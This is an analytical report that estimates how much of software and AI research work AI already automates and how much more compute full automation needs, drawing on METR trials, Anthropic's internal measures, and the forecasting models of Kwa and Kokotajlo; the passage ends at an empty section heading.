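Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that horizons differ enormously between kinds of software work, which a single figure does not show. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program, he tentatively estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. That is around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long. He thinks the horizon is much shorter at 90% reliability.

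AI does so well on these tasks because it can write its own tests and keep working until the program passes them. A bad decision wastes some time, but a later test exposes it. Because the results are easy to check, developers can also use the same kind of automatic score to train the model.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. With one or two hours of written guidance and a few reminders, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. He also gave it the AI research task of improving something that experts had already optimised well, and it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Its main weakness was finding good ideas and deciding which deserved more time.

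He thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. At 0.37 OOM per doubling of the horizon, the easily checked tasks are about 1.6 OOM ahead of METR's suite, and ordinary company tasks are 0.4 to 0.6 OOM behind it. A forecaster who saw only the software projects would underestimate the distance to the Automated Coder by about 2 OOM.

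That distance could grow. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement in fields without much reinforcement learning depends mainly on pretraining, which he guesses is improving two or three times more slowly than AI overall. Even so, what he saw raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He reasons that AI with very strong engineering skills would speed up research even if people still had to supply the ideas, and that developers might find ways to turn more of their research into tasks that AI can check.

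The spread is probably larger for work outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the longest horizons are a thousand times the shortest and every field needs 0.37 OOM of compute per doubling, the slowest field needs 3.7 OOM more compute than the fastest to reach any given horizon. Fields where it is hard to tell good work from bad may also need more compute for each doubling, and METR has the least data on those fields.

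## Measured speed-ups in software and AI research

A time horizon measures the length of task that a model can finish, but not how much of a working week such tasks fill. Researchers can estimate that share by timing people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. Forecasters can then convert the measured speed-up, or uplift, into an automated share by making a few assumptions, some of them doubtful.

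### METR's two trials

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects in early 2025. The developers picked 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists on live projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), whereas many earlier studies had found a speed-up on artificial tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

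That result is out of date because it describes the tools of February to June 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, which are uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group.

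METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

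A trial could greatly understate the uplift from AI if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, an uplift of 1.8x, but if the developer holds back the long task, the trial would measure no uplift.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. Working this way may account for much of the gain. In a separate study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long each piece of work would have taken without AI. The ratio of estimated time to time actually spent ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven staff. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents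 at a time on average, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR treats these ratios as soft upper limits on each person's uplift, since staff use the agent where they expect it to help and the judge usually estimated longer times than people did.

### What staff report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be accurate, since a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but find it only slightly useful.

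There are good reasons to discount even the lower figures. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR staff, who know about that finding, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged both claims overstated.

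Anthropic's internal surveys show a much steeper rise. AI Futures Project reports a median uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, from a sample drawn from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a median of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. AI Futures Project lists the same 4x as a geometric mean. The two surveys don't establish a clear trend because their samples differ, although the heaviest users would probably report more uplift than their colleagues.

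Anthropic asked staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded low-value extras. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys instead think of the tasks they do now. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat below 4x. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report on earlier models, says that calibrated answers are hard to get from surveys like these.

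### What the code shows

Records of finished work don't rely on people's memories, but someone still has to judge what the work is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8x as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much research those extra lines represent. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

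Output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises 8x and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The result changes little if code substitutes for other work more or less easily than this formula assumes. If extra code were of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend their freed time on other work, and they would produce 8x as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast. That speed-up would free enough time to raise total output by about 2.75x.

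The 8x figure is the weak point. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 8x by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4x as much code, and a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps most with routine code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Anthropic's code also includes code for its products, which don't directly advance research. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, and he says others at METR disagree.

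In its April 2026 documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the acceleration of its overall AI progress "well short of" a doubling. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55, so a 2.83x uplift in labour speeds up progress by 1.77x. Converting the overall figure into an automated share therefore gives too low a number.

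Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each change merged by 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days on which these people contributed contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The share of days with at least 12 hours rose from 14.9% to 25.1%.

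Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day without AI, so AI was clearly helping on those days. But the first quarter in the series has only 101 contributor-days, and both shares fell in the following quarter before they rose. The three models also gave different estimates, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the median change. Epoch AI calls the result an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler.

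The gains from AI shrink at later stages of software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes one possible reason for the gap. It cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, which show review time, bugs per developer and incidents per merged change all growing several times faster than individual output. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck there too.

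### The laboratories' own measures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said on X that Claude had written all his code for over two months, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny still had a full-time job, because someone has to decide what to build, explain it to the model and judge the results. Counting lines of code doesn't measure that work.

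Anthropic's newer R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the whole job. Its scale, which Epoch AI developed, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without anyone's help.

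Claude did much of the rating as well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. The grader may be fair, but Anthropic is using its own product to evaluate that product, and outsiders can't yet repeat the exercise.

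The jump from 1% to 26% also partly reflects the threshold. If Claude was doing slightly less than "most" of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August.

It's hard to convert the index into time saved, because the same scores are consistent with different savings. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads now take people 20% of the time they used to, the 64% of work at AL3 takes 60% of the time it used to, and the rest takes as long as before. People then save 46% of their time overall. If AL3 work instead takes 90% of the time it used to, they save 27%.

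Anthropic's tests of research skill help explain why so much work stops short of full autonomy. When Anthropic asked Claude to make some model-training code run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3x with Opus 4 to about 52x with Mythos Preview. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Choosing what to do next is harder. At 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

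OpenAI's internal records track how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The agents still fall short on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates have risen since March, contrary to Ramez Naam's view in September that there was no real improvement on such work. His doubts are better supported on reliability, which has improved more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. When an agent fails half the time, someone has to check every result.

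None of these figures is an automated share in Davidson's sense. Lines of code have no fixed economic value, an AL4 task still involves a person, and a success rate describes only the tasks in the sample. Davidson also asks what AI could profitably do if a firm had a year to reorganise, whereas the company measures cover how staff use AI now and exclude its running costs. Current use understates the share if a team could already hand over a task but hasn't reorganised to do so.

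### From uplift to automated share

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the usual conversion. If AI does a share s of the work in no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, then the uplift U is:

U = 1 ÷ (1 − s), so s = 1 − 1 ÷ U

An uplift of 1.2x therefore implies a share of 17%, 2x implies 50% and 4x implies 75%. The share rises more slowly as uplift grows, so if a survey reports 4x when the true uplift is 3x, the implied share is 75% instead of 67%. A share of 95% would require an uplift of 20x.

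The formula treats any time saved as full automation. If an autocomplete tool makes every task 1.2x as fast, the formula gives an automated share of 17%, even though AI can't do any of the tasks by itself. The share also measures working time, which matches economic value only if an hour is worth about the same on every task.

Extra low-value work raises the estimated speed-up. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing a program. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a program change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour, so the engineer writes as many documents as before but makes five times as many program changes.

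| How the engineer measures the gain | Uplift | Share from Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to redo the old workload | 1.67x | 40% |
| Value produced | 2.24x | 55% |
| Time the new workload would take by hand | 3x | 67% |

AI removes four fifths of the time from half of the old job, so the correct answer is a 40% time saving. The other two measures include program changes that weren't worth the time without AI. Such work is common. In an Anthropic survey cited by METR, 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have made them without AI.

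The same correction applies to Kwa's estimate. If AI helps only with coding, which used to take half the time, a 2.5x uplift in value means coding has become 6.25 times as fast. The old workload would then take 58% of its former time, so the share is 42%, compared with 60% from the simple formula. However fast coding gets, the share can't pass 50% until AI also takes over other parts of the job.

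Time spent checking AI's work can make the formula's estimate too low or too high. Suppose AI could do 40% of a job, but a person needs a quarter of the time that part used to take to check the output. The job then takes 70% as long as before, so the uplift is 1.43x and the formula gives 30%, which understates what AI can do. But if a programmer merges the code quickly and a colleague spends the next day finding the bugs, the programmer's measured uplift is higher than the team's. A trial that times individual tasks includes the programmer's own checking but can miss the colleague's.

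Self-reports nearly always seem to overstate the speed-up. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought they were working at about 1.2x their normal speed when they were at 0.84x, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by the same factor gives 2.8x, or a share of 64%, and dividing the 2x at the top of METR's survey gives 1.4x, or 29%. This correction is crude because those developers had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff do, and nobody has measured the bias for current models.

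Taken at face value, the measurements allow almost anything from 4% to 75%:

| Evidence | Uplift | Share from Amdahl's law | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, new developers | 1.04x | 4% | Too low |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22x | 18% | Too low |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | 29% to 50% | Too high |
| Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour | 1.7x | 41% | Unclear |
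| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers | 2.5x | 60% | Too high |
| Anthropic's March 2026 poll | 4x | 75% | Too high |

The lowest rows describe open-source developers using the tools of late 2025, and the highest describe researchers inside a leading AI company some months later, so part of the spread reflects real differences in speed-up. For software and AI research at the leading companies in mid-2026, a range of 20% to 60% seems reasonable, centred on about 40%. The lower end requires that the trials missed little and that staff greatly overrate their tools. The upper end requires that Anthropic's staff are roughly right about their old projects and that AI is helping with much besides code. The middle rests largely on Kwa's corrected figure and Greenblatt's estimate, which are judgements by people who know each other's work. No trial has yet tested that middle figure on researchers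 inside an AI company.

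## From measured speed-up to the compute still needed

If AI can do about 40% of the work in software and AI research, forecasting full automation still requires knowing how fast that share rises with effective compute. Two forecasting models estimate this from uplift. Thomas Kwa's model, from February 2026, covers AI research and development, and the AI Futures Project's model, from August, covers coding. Neither covers all cognitive work, so the compute gaps below are smaller than the gap to full automation.

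### Kwa's logistic model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa wanted something simpler that didn't use time horizons at all. METR published his version, which has eight parameters and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It gives the automated share of AI research, f, as

f = σ(v(ln E − ln E_half))

- E is the effective compute of the best AI.
- E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks in AI research.
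- σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).
- v is the speed of automation. Multiplying E by e^(1/v) takes the share from 50% to 73%, so a larger 1/v means slower automation.

Kwa chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that, once AI does more than half the work, each further step in capability removes a constant fraction of the remaining work. He put f in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x, and 1/v at 1.5 to 4.2. His colleague David Rein would raise the lower end of the range for 1/v to 2.1.

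The gap is easiest to calculate from the odds, which are the automated share divided by the share left to people. The odds are 0.6 at 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range, and 99 at 99%, which is 165 times as high. The natural logarithm of 165 is 5.1. Multiplying 5.1 by 1/v and dividing by 2.3, to convert to powers of ten, gives the gap in OOM. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless the text credits someone else.

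| Share in January 2026 | Gap to 99% at 1/v = 1.5 | At 1/v = 2.85 | At 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 OOM | 7.0 OOM | 10.4 OOM |
| 37.5% | 3.3 OOM | 6.3 OOM | 9.3 OOM |
| 50% | 3.0 OOM | 5.7 OOM | 8.4 OOM |

The gap depends more on the slope than on the present share. Doubling the share from 25% to 50% shortens the gap by 1.4 OOM at the middle slope, and the wider range of 20% to 60% that the uplift measurements support for mid-2026 changes it by only 2.2 OOM. Moving from one end of the slope range to the other changes it by about 6 OOM.

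The automation slope over the tenfold increase in effective compute centred on a 50% share is 37 percentage points at 1/v = 1.5, 20 points at 2.85 and 14 points at 4.2. If AI went from doing 40% of the work to 60% over a tenfold increase, that would be good evidence for the middle column (1/v = 2.85).

### From the gap to Kwa's date

At the working rate of 1.1 OOM a year, the middle case of 6.3 OOM takes 5.7 years, which would put 99% automation in autumn 2031. Kwa doesn't assume a constant rate. He calculates how fast the efficiency of algorithms, S, improves:

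dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so as f rises with L fixed, each remaining task gets more labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better.

Kwa assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and he draws the uncertain inputs at random from his ranges. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 later in the note. That is about a year later than the constant rate gives, partly because growth in compute and staff slows.

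The date is most sensitive to 1/v and β. The median moves to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, which means that going from 50% to 73% takes at least 37 times as much effective compute. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, gives 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute barely affects the date because Kwa expects both to grow quickly. A reader who added stronger bottlenecks between tasks found that they delayed automation by perhaps two years and mattered less than the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute.

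Kwa made some assumptions that lean towards later dates. In the model, AI never does all of the work, and it can't make up for a task it does badly by doing more of another. The model also has no separate term for research taste, so it leaves out the extra acceleration that AI with superhuman taste might bring. Even so, in most simulations, AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 as it does now.

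Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, because the prediction depends heavily on a slope that nobody has measured. When a forecaster from AI Futures Project told him his model was implausibly confident about 99% automation before 2040, he agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output.

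### AI Futures Project's uplift method

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a method for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive that uses coding uplift instead of time horizons. It tracks uplift minus 1, which is the output AI adds as a multiple of what people produce without it. The simple version assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate until coding is fast enough for the Automated Coder.

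Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or about 21 months. At the working rate, AI would gain 2 OOM of effective compute in that time and reach the milestone in about May 2028. Other starting points give these results:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to 20x | Time at five months each | Effective compute still needed |
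|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | 4.1 OOM |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | 3.0 OOM |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | 2.0 OOM |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | 1.2 OOM |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, which comes from the newly recruited developers in METR's second trial. The last row uses Anthropic's staff poll. The target matters less than either the starting point or the doubling time. The full AI Futures Model puts the Automated Coder at 32x in the median case, and using that instead of 20x adds only three and a half months.

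This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, whose target is much less certain. But a reader of the August update questioned what a target of 20x means. Programmers who work 20 times as fast with AI may still be indispensable, because the AI would produce nothing useful without them. Evidence that AI can finish projects without a programmer would show more directly whether a company could do without its engineers.

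### How fast uplift is growing

The five-month doubling time is the least secure of Kokotajlo's three inputs. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the long-run trend in capability. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

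AI Futures Project reasons that staff who exaggerate their uplift won't distort the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. That is true if they always overstate the gain by the same proportion, but it may not be if they overstate their whole speed of work. Dividing both survey figures by 1.4, roughly the error METR found among its developers in early 2025, gives 0.89x and 2.9x. The first figure is below 1, which would mean AI slowed people down, so there would be no doubling time to calculate.

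Code output provides a check that doesn't depend on what staff remember. Kwa gives Anthropic's code output per person as 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. His square-root rule converts these to uplifts of about 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. Uplift minus 1 doubled every 3.6 months on average over the whole period, but the doubling time was 2.4 months between the first two quarters and 8 months between the last two.

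The first jump came with Mythos Preview, so the average may mostly reflect that one strong model. More verbose AI code could also inflate the growth, though Kwa thinks most of the rise since late 2025 is real because AI was already writing most of the code by then. Five months is believable given these figures, but they don't rule out eight.

### Why the two models give different gaps

For a fair comparison, suppose both models start at an uplift of 1.6x and end at 20x. By Amdahl's law, these uplifts correspond to automated shares of 37.5% and 95%. Kwa's model with 1/v = 2.85 implies a need for 4.3 orders of magnitude more compute, while Kokotajlo's five-month doubling implies 2.3.

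It would be natural to blame the shapes of the curves, since a logistic flattens near the top and an exponential keeps rising. But that isn't the reason. For an uplift U, Amdahl's law and Kwa's equation together give

U − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E_half)^v

Uplift minus 1 is the same thing as the odds in Kwa's model. When effective compute grows at a steady rate, his equation also makes uplift minus 1 double at a steady rate. The share flattens while the uplift keeps climbing, because automating half of the last 10% of a job doubles the uplift but adds only 5 points to the share. The simple uplift method and Kwa's equation therefore have the same shape, and they give different gaps only because of the slope:

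| Slope | Effective compute per doubling of uplift minus 1 | Doubling time at 1.1 OOM a year | Gap from 1.6x to 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, 1/v = 1.5 | 0.45 OOM | 4.9 months | 2.3 OOM |
| Kokotajlo, five months | 0.46 OOM | 5 months | 2.3 OOM |
| Kwa, 1/v = 2.85 | 0.86 OOM | 9.4 months | 4.3 OOM |
| Kwa, 1/v = 4.2 | 1.26 OOM | 13.8 months | 6.3 OOM |

Kokotajlo's median slope is almost exactly the fastest that Kwa considers plausible. Their estimates of current uplift are close. If uplift was 1.6x in January 2026 and uplift minus 1 doubled every 9.4 months, uplift would have reached 2x in August, which is Kokotajlo's figure. From there, uplift would reach 20x in May 2028 at Kokotajlo's slope, or around the end of 2029, after 3.6 OOM, at the middle of Kwa's range.

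Part of this difference should exist even if both forecasts are right, because coding is easier to automate than research as a whole. Suppose AI speeds up only coding, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. The square-root rule then converts a 2x coding uplift into a 1.4x research uplift, and a 20x coding uplift into 4.5x. Moving from 1.4x to 4.5x at the middle of Kwa's range takes 2.6 OOM instead of 3.6, which removes more than half of the gap between the two forecasts.

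"Uplift" can also mean two different things. In AI Futures Project's December model, parallel uplift is like having more engineers, and serial uplift is like having the same engineers work faster. Doubling the staff doesn't halve the time a project takes, so the model treats serial uplift as the square root of parallel uplift. Under that rule, a serial uplift of 2x equals a parallel uplift of 4x, and Amdahl's law would give an automated share of 75% instead of 50%. Kwa's February model uses parallel uplift, but his later estimate of 2.5x for Anthropic's researchers is serial, so it can't be used in that model without conversion.

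In the full AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI automates follows a logistic curve that levels off at 105% by default, so unlike on Kwa's curve, AI reaches 100% at a finite amount of compute. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. If his own curve had the same ceiling, going from 37.5% to 99% at the middle slope would take 4.2 OOM instead of 6.3. Curves with a longer tail than Kwa's would require more than 6.3.

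If the largest models of 2026 use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, these gaps imply that a 20x uplift would require about 1.3 × 10^29 effective FLOP in 2026 terms on Kokotajlo's slope and about 5 × 10^30 on the middle of Kwa's range. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2022, the larger figure is about twice what the 2025 revision of Davidson's model implies for all cognitive work. Either the true slope is steeper than the middle of Kwa's range, or the revision's requirement is too low.

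### Estimating the slope from two dates

A forecaster who knows the automated share at two dates can calculate the slope instead of guessing it. Kwa tried this in a forum exchange with AI Futures Project, responding to doubt that uplift could narrow forecasts much. He supposed that AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which means the odds grew 2.4-fold, from 0.25 to 0.6. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the share would reach 95% at the end of 2029.

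Kwa was arguing against very late dates, such as the 2049 that the AI Futures Model can give. He estimated that AI would have automated 95% of AI research when horizons reached 14 years. The model required horizons of a century or more, so his estimate should bring the date to before about 2045.

To get a slope per OOM, he also needed the growth of effective compute during 2025, and he used 45x. His own forecasting model has 13x. The higher figure is close to what the AI Futures Model implies, since by one of its developers' accounts effective compute rose about 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 46x a year. The choice makes a large difference to the slope:

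- At 45x a year, 1/v is 4.3, just outside the slow end of Kwa's range, and reaching 95% takes 6.5 OOM.
- At the working rate of about 12.6x, 1/v is 2.9, near the middle of the range, and reaching 95% takes 4.3 OOM.

The date is the same in both cases as long as effective compute keeps growing at the chosen rate. The same applies to Kokotajlo's forecast. If effective compute grew 45x a year, it would grow by 2.9 OOM over his 21 months instead of 2, and his slope would fall well inside Kwa's range.

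Errors in the two shares do more damage, because the calculation depends on the difference between them. The next table gives the effective compute needed to go from the early 2026 share to 95%, at the working rate:

| Share in early 2025 | 25% in early 2026 | 37.5% in early 2026 | 50% in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 1.1 OOM |
| 10% | 4.0 OOM | 2.3 OOM | 1.5 OOM |
| 20% | 15.5 OOM | 4.3 OOM | 2.3 OOM |

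All nine combinations are consistent with Kwa's limit for 2025 and his range for 2026, yet the gap runs from about 1 OOM to more than 15. The bottom left figure is so large because it assumes a rise from only 20% to 25% in a year when effective compute grew more than tenfold. Progress in the right-hand column seems too fast, because it implies that AI could do 67% to 81% of the work by mid-2026, while the uplift measurements support 20% to 60%.

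The method is fragile, as a small correction during the exchange shows. Kwa had calculated the 37.5% from an uplift of 1.6x on AI Futures Project's website. The forecaster he was debating then explained that the uplift figure was out of date and should have been 1.8x, which gives a share of 44%. With 20% still assumed for 2025, that change alone reduces the compute gap to 95% automation from 4.3 OOM to 3.0 OOM.

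The early figure is especially hard to know. METR's first trial supports a low share, but it didn't include researchers at AI companies. On a logistic curve, the gap between 1% and 5% matters as much as the gap between 37% and 75%, and no survey or trial could tell 1% from 5%. A slope of almost zero is therefore unlikely if the share did rise substantially in 2025, but the method can't distinguish Kokotajlo's slope from the middle of Kwa's range.

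More observations would help, and Kwa suggests getting them by repeating uplift studies over time, listing what AI newly automates each year, and giving older models the jobs that people now hand to newer ones. The last is attractive because it compares two levels of effective compute on the same work, with the same people judging the results. Kwa and his critic from AI Futures Project both thought uplift could plausibly become a better guide than time horizons by the end of 2026.

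### When three methods agree

AI Futures Project now has a third way to estimate the compute needed for an Automated Coder, besides uplift and time horizons. It relates the leading AI company's revenue to capability. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the method extrapolates this trend to the revenue a company might have when the Automated Coder arrives. The forecasters combine all three methods and give uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became somewhat more confident as a result.

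He says he guessed the inputs without working out what answers they would give. But the forecasters concede that they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. Someone who already expects automated coding around 2028 could easily find a five-month doubling time more natural than a nine-month one, even without calculating what each implies.

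If uplift in August 2026 was between 1.2x and 4x and the doubling time is between 3.6 and 9.4 months, the simple method gives dates from mid-2027 to autumn 2031. Estimates based on time horizons can vary even more. With inputs this uncertain, three methods can agree because all three are accurate, or because one person's expectations shaped the inputs to each.

All three methods also rely on the same simulation. Each method sets the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder, and the simulation then calculates when developers will have that much. If the simulation overestimates growth in compute or algorithmic progress, all three dates will be too early. The methods draw on many of the same models and companies too, so a burst of progress like the one in early 2026 raises all three trends at once.

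Kokotajlo mentions a fourth result that points the same way. Events have moved at roughly 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the distance to the Automated Coder when they wrote the scenario. The comparison tests how quickly the world has covered that distance so far, not whether the distance is right.

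The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, but as evidence about the date it should count for little more than a single method. Kwa's model is a somewhat better check, because a different person chose its inputs and it doesn't use time horizons, though he adapted its structure from the AI Futures Model. At the middle of his range, the model reaches a 20x uplift about a year and a half later than Kokotajlo expects.

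Kokotajlo's colleagues were more cautious about the results. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's probabilities of an Automated Coder were too high, and he lowered them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. All three forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the date even if every compute estimate were right.

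## Evidence from paid knowledge work

Software suits AI unusually well, so progress there may not carry over to accounting, design and management. The compute estimates for coding are informative about all cognitive work if progress does carry over, but could be much too low for full automation if it doesn't. Results from two tests on paid work seem to conflict. In February 2026, the best AI models matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on one test but completed only 4% of the projects on the other.

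### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of office work. It includes 44 mostly digital occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

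For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

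The 74% is the share of comparisons the model won or tied, not the share of work it can automate. A model as good as a professional should score a little over 50%, because it would win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, and ties count in its favour. Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. The judgements are also noisy, since human graders agree with each other only 71% of the time.

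Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 whole freelance projects, each with the brief, the input files and the finished work. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The projects took people 29 hours and cost $633 on average. For one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features.

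Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. When the benchmark launched, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last figure represents only about 38 projects, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 11% to 20%.

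### Why the same models score so differently

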